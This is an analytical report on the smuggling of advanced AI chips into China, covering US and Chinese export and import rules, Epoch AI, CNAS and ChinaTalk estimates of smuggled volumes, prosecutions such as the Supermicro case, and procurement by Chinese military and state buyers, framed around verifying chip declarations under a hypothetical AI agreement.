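# From commercial AI chip smuggling to state-directed covert procurement: what the known cases can and cannot show

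## The question and the quantities being compared

AI chip smuggling is the illegal movement of advanced AI processors past export controls. These are national rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries, users or uses, or require a license for it. Since October 2022, the most important controls have been American and the main destination has been China. Nearly all the public evidence concerns commercial smuggling, in which private parties illegally supply controlled chips for profit. State-directed covert procurement is secret acquisition that a government orders, pays for and manages for its own program.

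The difference matters to people who study international agreements on AI. They want to know how many chips a government could obtain in secret if it had promised to limit its AI development, and the commercial cases are the largest body of evidence they have. They take the number of chips smugglers moved and infer that a state could move at least that many, about that many, or at most that many. Any of these inferences might be right, because a government has more money than a trader and can call on an intelligence service, but it also has more to lose if someone finds the chips.

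### AI accelerators and the H100-equivalent

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these multiplications at once. Developers link thousands of accelerators to train a large model. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, the later Blackwell generation includes the B200, and its newest platform is Vera Rubin.

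Very few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs them but owns no chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes them for Nvidia and its American rival AMD, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Latecomers struggle to catch up because a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and learning to get a high share of working chips out of it takes years of volume production. Buyers also tend to stay with Nvidia because much AI software relies on its programming tools. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year.

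China has its own accelerators, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, but in smaller numbers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites estimates that imply fewer than half a million Chinese chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. A buyer who wants more than that has to draw on the same production lines as everyone else. Smuggled chips therefore usually begin as an apparently lawful purchase. Diversion is the step at which they leave the lawful supply chain for a forbidden destination.

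Because chip models differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. They multiply the number of chips of each model by that model's speed relative to an H100, then add up the results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of smuggling to China, measures speed in dense 8-bit operations per second, which are calculations on short numbers with no credit for skipping zeros. In Epoch's conversions, an A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.3 H100e and a B200 as about 2.5. The alleged diversion cases on Epoch's list come to about 157,000 chips but about 282,000 H100e, so confusing the two units can nearly double a figure.

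The H100e unit measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China to comply with earlier controls, counts as about 0.15 H100e. But the H20 moves data to and from memory faster than an H100 does, and memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can answer users. An H100e total is therefore a better guide to the models a country could train than to how widely it could deploy them.

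### The American controls, from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. In October 2022 it began to require licenses for exports to China of all chips above certain performance levels, including the A100 and H100. A second rule took effect on November 17, 2023. It kept the China-wide requirement and adjusted the performance limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It also began to require licenses for exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement had never lapsed.

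Exporters had some reason to be unsure which rules would apply. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for the whole world, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 BIS imposed a license requirement on the H20, of which China had already imported almost $18 billion worth, and it lifted the restriction in July.

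The larger reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump cleared the sale of the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on January 15, 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would deny such license applications, but it now decides them case by case. Eligible chips must fall below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and below 6,500 gigabytes per second in memory bandwidth. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the chip at the center of the 2022 controls can now be lawfully exported to China, at least in principle. The B200 exceeds the limit.

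Applicants must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that this cap would allow about 890,000 chips. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The testing also has a fiscal purpose because, as Tang and Tran explain, it brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

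Approvals came close to that number. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Far fewer chips were delivered. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 per chip, the H100 price implied by some of Epoch's cases, that revenue would represent fewer than 100,000 chips.

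The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, third countries where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

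It also reaches chips that never enter China. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent abroad chips that it could not import. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total, the capacity of about 760 H100s. Data centers that already sold such access have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

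### China's limits on imports

Beijing also restricts imports, so American export approvals alone do not determine how many chips reach China. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025, Chinese authorities limited purchases of it, and they have treated the H200 similarly. Chinese officials license H200 imports case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By August 2026 the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, though Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips. Tang and Tran mention reports that some import approvals also depended on buying domestic chips in a ratio of 70 to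 30.

Regulators told the companies that they could ship to Hong Kong. This fits both sets of rules because Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, and American export law treats it as part of China, where the case-by-case policy applies. BIS still presumes denial for Chinese-owned data centers in most other places.

Chinese law does not forbid the resale of chips exported in breach of another country's controls, and a fairly open grey market for them has developed in China. A Chinese company that buys there has little reason to hide the purchase from its own government, though it may want to hide it from Nvidia and American investigators.

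### The agreement scenario

Suppose several states, including the United States and China, agree to limit AI development. They might cap the computing power used to train any single model, or the total that each country may operate. To make the cap verifiable, each state declares how many AI chips are on its territory and where they are, and inspectors or technical monitors check the declarations against what they find. A state that wants to exceed the cap unnoticed then needs a covert program, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties, and that program needs undeclared chips.

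Such chips could come from three sources. The state could leave some of its existing stock out of its first declaration, and chips smuggled in years earlier would be well suited to this because no lawful sales record shows them in the country. It could also make chips in secret, or buy them abroad through intermediaries once the agreement was in force. The record of commercial smuggling is directly relevant to the first source because it helps inspectors judge how large an unrecorded stock might already exist. Its relevance to secret purchases is much less certain.

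One reason is that the legal setting would change. The United States now forbids the sales, but China has not promised to refuse the chips. Under an agreement, the buying government would itself be violating a commitment, and a single undeclared data center could expose the violation. The supplying countries would probably also track their chips more closely, since the treaty would depend on counting them. Proposals differ on how closely.

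### Four quantities

Discussions of smuggling often move between four numbers as if they were one.

| Quantity | What it covers | How analysts arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| Known total | Chips that prosecutors or journalists have publicly linked to smuggling | By adding up cases |
| True total | All the chips that smugglers have moved | By estimating how many cases stay hidden |
| State reach today | Chips a government could secretly obtain under the rules of December 2026 | By inference from the first two |
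| State reach under an agreement | Chips a government could secretly obtain while other parties check its declarations | By inference, for a system that does not yet exist |

For the end of 2025, Epoch AI puts the known total at nearly 300,000 H100e and the true total at about 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The word "known" overstates the certainty of the first figure, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the diverted chips may never have reached China. For these reasons, Epoch says its count is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Both figures are still about past events, so better evidence could correct them.

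State reach is a capacity, so past sales can reveal it only if we know what limited them. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100e because their customers did not want more at the going price, a government that offered more money could have had more chips. If the smugglers had run out of companies willing to front for them, extra money would have bought less. Some evidence suggests that demand was one of the limits. More than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, around the time of the H20 ban, and Epoch attributes part of the growth in smuggling that year to changes in the controls. This shows that supply could expand when buyers wanted more, but not how much further it could have expanded.

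The export rules have also changed since the recorded smuggling took place. Up to the end of 2025, an exporter could generally send advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a license if the customer was not Chinese-owned, and Epoch's largest cases include a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. That route narrowed in November 2026. Meanwhile, some sales of the H200, which buyers once had to get from smugglers, have become lawful. An estimate of state reach today has to account for both changes, which may have opposite effects, because tighter licensing makes diversion harder while lawful sales may leave fewer commercial buyers competing for smuggled chips.

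An agreement would change the conditions even more, because it would affect who checks the chips and how long the buyer must keep them hidden. The same figure of 660,000 H100e could therefore underestimate what a determined government could obtain today and still overestimate what it could obtain under inspection.

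## How many chips commercial smugglers have moved, and how that is known

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025. The estimate comes from a model based mostly on indictments and newspaper investigations. No customs office or court has counted the chips. Every smuggled chip is diverted outside China and then delivered to a buyer inside it, so analysts can count chips either when they are diverted or when they are resold, and the two totals should roughly agree.

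Epoch's diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its resale estimate has a median of about 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published figure blends the two and gives more weight to diversion, because indictments often contain specific quantities. Its median is still closer to the resale median, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging random draws from them pushes the median up.

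If the estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or more than half at the top of the interval.

### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion method starts from Epoch's list of alleged cases. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the list's 282,000 H100e: one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and one involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (about 111,000). The other ten total about 30,000, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

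Epoch then reduces the count to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. The size of the increase depends on the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled chips that authorities or journalists ever learn about.

The estimated total depends heavily on the detection rate, as a rough hand calculation shows. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers were diverted to China, along with between none and all of the chips missing from Megaspeed. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, give about 190,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes that reporting is about 80 percent accurate overall, which reduces the figure to about 150,000. Dividing this by the detection rate gives the total.

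| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 60% | 250,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

These results are close to Epoch's own median and interval for diversion, so the detection rate accounts for most of the spread. Nobody has measured that rate, and depending on the value assumed, the same evidence supports a total of 190,000 or one eight times as large.

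Epoch also gives inconsistent ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The discrepancy has little effect on the central estimate or the upper end, but it changes the lower end, which the hand calculation puts at 250,000 H100e with 60 percent detection and 190,000 with 80 percent.

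Epoch bases its median on detection rates for other kinds of crime, citing 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because detection is easier than interception. Investigators who catch a repeat chip smuggler can often uncover earlier sales too, whereas police who seize one shipment of drugs learn little about the shipments they missed. That seems right for firms that kept records and traded for years. The comparison with tax is weaker, because tax authorities receive a return from almost everyone they might audit, while no agency receives regular reports on where exported AI chips are.

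### Counting the sellers in China

The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in the grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and contacted 25 of them directly. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts.

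Sales per seller are much less certain. Epoch's range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. One seller told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. For the months of the H20 ban in 2025, Epoch allowed for larger sellers, because the *Financial Times* had reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, moved almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

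The middle of these ranges for 2024, about 75 dealers with 1,600 chips each, gives roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch then adds chips that bypass dealers, because a company can set up its own firm abroad to buy chips and bring them in. It assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total in this example to almost 150,000. The full model gives a higher figure because a few very large dealers raise the average.

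The resale estimate offers a partial check on the assumed detection rate. If smugglers moved 700,000 H100e and the corrected known cases come to 150,000, the detection rate was about 21 percent, close to Epoch's assumption. But across the interval around the resale estimate, the rate ranges from about 7 to 65 percent.

The two methods also share some evidence. Five cases appear on both the diversion list and the resale list, and much of the information for both comes from the same few newspaper investigations. Supermicro servers were prominent in the $1 billion trade that the *Financial Times* reported for the months of the H20 ban, and Epoch cannot tell how many of them later appeared in the Supermicro indictment.

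### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch's resale model closely follows an earlier one in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with an interval from under 20,000 to almost 800,000.

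Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and pass them to dealers in China. In the second, between one and ten real cloud companies in Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year from manufacturers and divert at least 40 percent of them. They estimated a 95 percent chance that the dealer route was in use during 2024, but only about a 20 percent chance for the cloud route, because nearly all the reporting at the time concerned dealers. The two largest cases now known both involve bulk orders by a single company in Southeast Asia, which is much closer to the cloud route.

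Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online platforms for their CNAS report and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who mentioned their stock, those selling servers reported about 1,200 chips on average and those selling cards about 400. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be just under 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings were likely fake and large deals would not appear on such sites.

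In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e (from CNAS) | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

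ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates differ partly because they treat the mix of chips differently. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer Blackwell chips, and ChinaTalk assumes fewer. ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate for 2024 as a full H100e. Epoch converts the same chips to about 103,000 H100e, because roughly a third of them were older A100s.

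The three estimates are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the CNAS model. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was already supposed to allow for undetected smuggling, but ChinaTalk raised it by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after news of the Supermicro indictment.

ChinaTalk attempted a more independent check. One author added up China's computing power by source, another inferred it from what Chinese AI companies would need to train and run their models, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of that total, and the interval around the total by source runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The smuggled amount could be half or double the estimate, and the two totals would still be consistent.

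### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

Researchers had tried to predict the scale of smuggling before most of it happened. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated how many advanced chips "China-linked actors" could smuggle in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and enforcement stayed as it was. Their central estimate was 5,500, with a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000 and about a 20 percent chance of more than 25,000. Later that year, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) forecast thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Grunewald and Fist recalled in 2025 that this earlier work had implied a 50 percent chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

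Their later estimate for 2024 was 11 times that number. For 2025, Epoch's median estimate is 280,000 chips, which is about 50 times Grunewald and Aird's central forecast and above the top of their interval.

Comparing a forecast with another estimate is an imperfect test, especially when Grunewald worked on both. But the Supermicro case alone is enough to judge the central forecast. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At about $31,000 per chip, the average price in Epoch's figures for that case, this is about 16,000 chips. One group of smugglers would have moved three times as many chips in about three weeks as the forecasters expected all smugglers to move in a year.

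Grunewald and Aird correctly predicted that smuggling would grow if fewer chips were legally available in China and if the gap in quality widened. Both things happened. Within weeks of their paper, the United States banned the slightly weakened chips that Nvidia had been selling to China, and in 2025 it restricted the H20. But they underestimated how much smuggling would grow in response, because they had seen only small deals and had also lowered their figure out of a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks.

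This error matters for estimates of what a state could do. The 2023 forecasts estimated how many chips a deliberate effort could smuggle, and CNAS cited the Chinese state's growing interest in AI as one reason to think such an effort might come. At the time, it described the existing trade as mostly the work of independent entrepreneurs. Most of the smuggling known since then also appears to be the work of private traders, and they exceeded the central forecasts by a wide margin.

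### Admissions, charges and press reports

The evidence behind the known total varies a great deal in strength. The clearest comes from defendants who have pleaded guilty.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case called Operation Gatekeeper, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and prosecutors say that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. The authorities seized chips worth over $50 million. Sums in press releases can include goods that never arrived. Epoch counts only 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China, worth about a third of the $160 million at ordinary prices.

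Two other men in the same investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had been charged but not convicted when the department published its account. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

The Supermicro case is far larger, and only part of it rests on an admission. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. The department gives a figure for only part of what allegedly then went to China, $510 million worth of servers in April and May 2025. Epoch quotes the indictment as alleging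 that "most of the servers" the company ordered at the defendants' direction went there, so Epoch treats $1.25 billion, half of that $2.5 billion total, as the minimum.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the charges became public. Supermicro is not a defendant.

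Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish that $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. If the plea does confirm the $510 million, and the mix of chips was the same as in the whole case, that amount would correspond to about 29,000 H100e. These and the Hao Global chips would bring the total supported by guilty pleas to about 11 percent of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch's list.

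Epoch's Megaspeed figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation, not an indictment. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had recorded the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage or awaiting installation, so Epoch's range for the case starts at zero.

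Prosecutors brought two more cases after Epoch published its estimate. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports, citing Ars Technica, that they are accused of helping forge documents to hide the exports. If the Taiwanese case involves some of the same servers as the American one, adding it to the known total would count those servers twice.

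On October 1, 2026, American agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. He faces charges over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government, which would distinguish the case from ordinary commercial smuggling. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reported that prosecutors allege he bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and routed them through Malaysia and Singapore. Two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid his firm more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024.

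One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers for about $7.6 million. If every server cost the same and held eight chips, as such servers typically do, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips. Neither Lui nor his company is on Epoch's list, so the known total for 2024 was probably still growing almost two years later.

No outlet appears to have reported a trial verdict in any of these cases by early December 2026. Apart from the guilty pleas, the evidence consists of journalism and of accusations that defendants have yet to answer in court.

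### Private brokers and a small enforcement agency

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds the same elements across five American prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia, and relabeled goods. In the larger cases, a manufacturer or distributor makes what looks like a lawful sale to a customer in the United States or a third country, and the false statement is about who will end up using the chips. None of the organizers needed to steal chips. They are private brokers, company owners and sales staff, and on the public evidence most of them did it for money.

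A manufacturer that asks few questions about its customers takes little legal risk. Under American law, an exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules willfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so, according to Grunewald and Fist. Even a manufacturer that checks its customers often sells through several layers of distributors and cannot tell who the final buyer is.

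The government has limited money and staff to make up for this. BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, to cover every controlled product and every country. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers in just three reported cases made more than twice that in profit. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, it reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also restrict its investigations inside China.

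The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for fiscal year 2026. In late November 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) still described the agency as having a fraction of the money that moves along the route it polices.

Weak enforcement makes smuggling cheaper and safer, so more of it probably happens, but investigators also find a smaller share of it. A low number of prosecutions is therefore compatible with little smuggling or a great deal. The volumes from 2024 and 2025 show what traders could move under weak enforcement, and they would be a poor guide to what anyone could move under strong enforcement.

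### Which schemes come to light

Researchers can study only the schemes that failed or leaked. A connection to the United States is one thing that makes this more likely, because American prosecutors can most easily reach people and companies there. The defendants in Operation Gatekeeper and the Lui case lived or did business in North America. A network that bought its chips from a reseller in Asia and never used an American bank or warehouse would be much harder for prosecutors to find.

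Dealers in the grey market also have to advertise for customers, so a reporter who poses as a buyer can find them. Epoch points out that journalists have far more trouble learning about schemes that a company runs entirely for itself. It assumes that dealers handle 82 percent of the trade, partly because all the known diversion cases went through middlemen. But using middlemen also makes a case easier to discover, so their presence in every known case is weak evidence about undiscovered ones.

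The size of a scheme has a less certain effect on whether it is detected. Large orders attract attention. Epoch notes that one broker's order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. The chips still went to China. Large schemes also involve more people who might talk, but their organizers can afford better cover. The Supermicro defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy inspectors.

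The public record can also lag behind investigations. BIS put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's customer long before prosecutors made the case public. Investigators may already know about other schemes that will not become public until 2027 or later.

Uneven detection can mislead analysts about how chips are smuggled as well as how many. Suppose, as an invented example, that careless and careful smugglers each move 100,000 chips, and that half of the careless group's chips are detected but only 5 percent of the careful group's. The known total is then 55,000 chips, or 27.5 percent of the 200,000 smuggled. An analyst who guessed that detection rate correctly would get the right total. But 91 percent of the known chips would come from careless smugglers, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that nearly all smuggling looks like theirs.

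Dividing by a detection rate can thus correct the estimated volume without correcting the picture of who smuggles and how. The average rate also should not be applied to any particular kind of buyer, because a detection rate of 25 percent for the whole trade is compatible with a far lower rate for an organization that does not advertise, has its own money and can punish people who talk.

Random inspection would avoid most of these biases, because it does not depend on smugglers' mistakes. In 2023, CNAS calculated that finding at least one missing chip with probability p would take ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S) inspections, where S is the number of controlled chips abroad and N is the number that smugglers have taken. If 10,000 of a million chips are missing, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one requires 229 inspections. Each inspection has a 1 percent chance of finding a missing chip, so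 the chance that all 229 find none is about 10 percent.

That is a small number next to the roughly 1,000 checks that BIS carried out on exported goods of all kinds in 2021. But the sample has to be drawn from a list of all the chips and their owners, which BIS did not have. Inspectors would also have to verify the chip itself. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up replica servers for a Commerce Department officer's visit in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China.

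## State buyers in the existing AI chip record

The commercial record on restricted AI chips includes purchases by Chinese state bodies. Chinese military units have named banned Nvidia chips in public tenders, and universities and government institutes have signed contracts for them. An FBI official said that Greg Lui had allegedly sold his servers to the Chinese government. In most of these cases, the state appears only as a customer, while private brokers find the chips and take the legal risk.

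Purchases by state buyers help predict what a government could obtain in secret only if we know how deeply the government was involved. A hospital's purchase of four chips from a local reseller is weak evidence of what Beijing could obtain if it took charge of the buying.

### Four degrees of state involvement

A government can be involved in the trade to four different degrees, and each requires its own kind of proof.

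| Degree | What the state does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates | Leaves private traders alone | Open advertising, permissive law, no prosecutions at home |
| Buys | Orders chips from private brokers through a ministry, military unit or public university | A tender, a contract or a payment from a public budget |
| Finances | Puts money into a buyer that looks private | Bank records, loan guarantees, owners who lead back to a state body |
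| Directs | Decides what to buy, chooses the people and manages the operation | Orders, accounts from participants, officials who control the purchases |

China's open grey market is enough to show that the state tolerates chip smuggling. A contract can show that a state body tried to buy chips. State finance is harder to prove because owners can hide behind layers of holding companies, and because state banks also lend to ordinary businesses. State direction of smuggling leaves the fewest public traces, and outsiders usually learn of it from leaks or from people who took part.

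Each degree of state involvement eases a different limit on volume. State purchases add customers, state money lets a company place orders it could not otherwise afford, and state direction can bring in people and methods that no trader has.

The scale concerns how the state helped to get the chips, not who uses them. A weapons laboratory may use chips that a trader smuggled purely for profit. The Chinese state also includes many separate buyers, so a military unit can spend its own budget on Nvidia servers while the central government urges companies to buy Chinese ones.

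### Military units and universities as customers

The largest collection of evidence on state buyers comes from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes the company's study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025. The buyers include every major branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). More than 540 records name a particular accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 and the H100 in 58. The slightly weakened versions that Nvidia made for China appear less often in total, with the A800 in 70 records and the H800 in 17.

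These 540 records begin three years before the October 2022 controls, and the 70 for the A800 date from the year or so when Nvidia could generally sell it to China, so they do not amount to 540 illegal purchases. But requests for the A100 and the H100 continued after the United States banned them.

WireScreen traced 374 companies behind the transactions. Some are large, publicly listed technology firms. Others have a single employee and exist only to bid for one military buyer, and some switched from trading food to distributing chips in a day. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which made the order look like a domestic purchase.

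The records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but do not document the final delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, but award notices cannot establish that. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* gives the example of Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that won a 780,000 yuan contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a military cyber unit. No record shows whether Sitonholy delivered them, though the US Commerce Department later sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA.

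Some chips probably arrived, because military units would be unlikely to keep awarding such contracts for years if nothing were delivered. The records also contain failures. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to reissue some tenders after the 2022 and 2023 controls. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and partly by using new kinds of suppliers.

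C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a similar pattern among civilian buyers. In 2024, it worked with the *New York Times* to review more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organizations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. A later, more detailed study (C4ADS 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, worth $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each.

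One of those buyers was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that the academy awarded a contract for four A100s to a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate. The subsidiary was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. In such a case, the state may be both buyer and seller in the final sale, even if a private smuggler brought the chips into the country.

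### Why public tenders show so few chips

The 56 chips are few compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025. That is about 140,000 in half a year, or 2,500 times as many. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes mid-2024 smuggling networks that were also far larger. Participants in eight networks showed journalists evidence that each had completed sales of more than $100 million.

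Part of the gap arises because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and buyers often include chips in large orders that cover many products. C4ADS itself says its total is "almost certainly" too low. Such a count can change easily. WireScreen (2026) identified 54 procurements of advanced AI hardware by Tsinghua University alone over seven months, though these included newer gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s, and WireScreen does not conclude that the hardware arrived.

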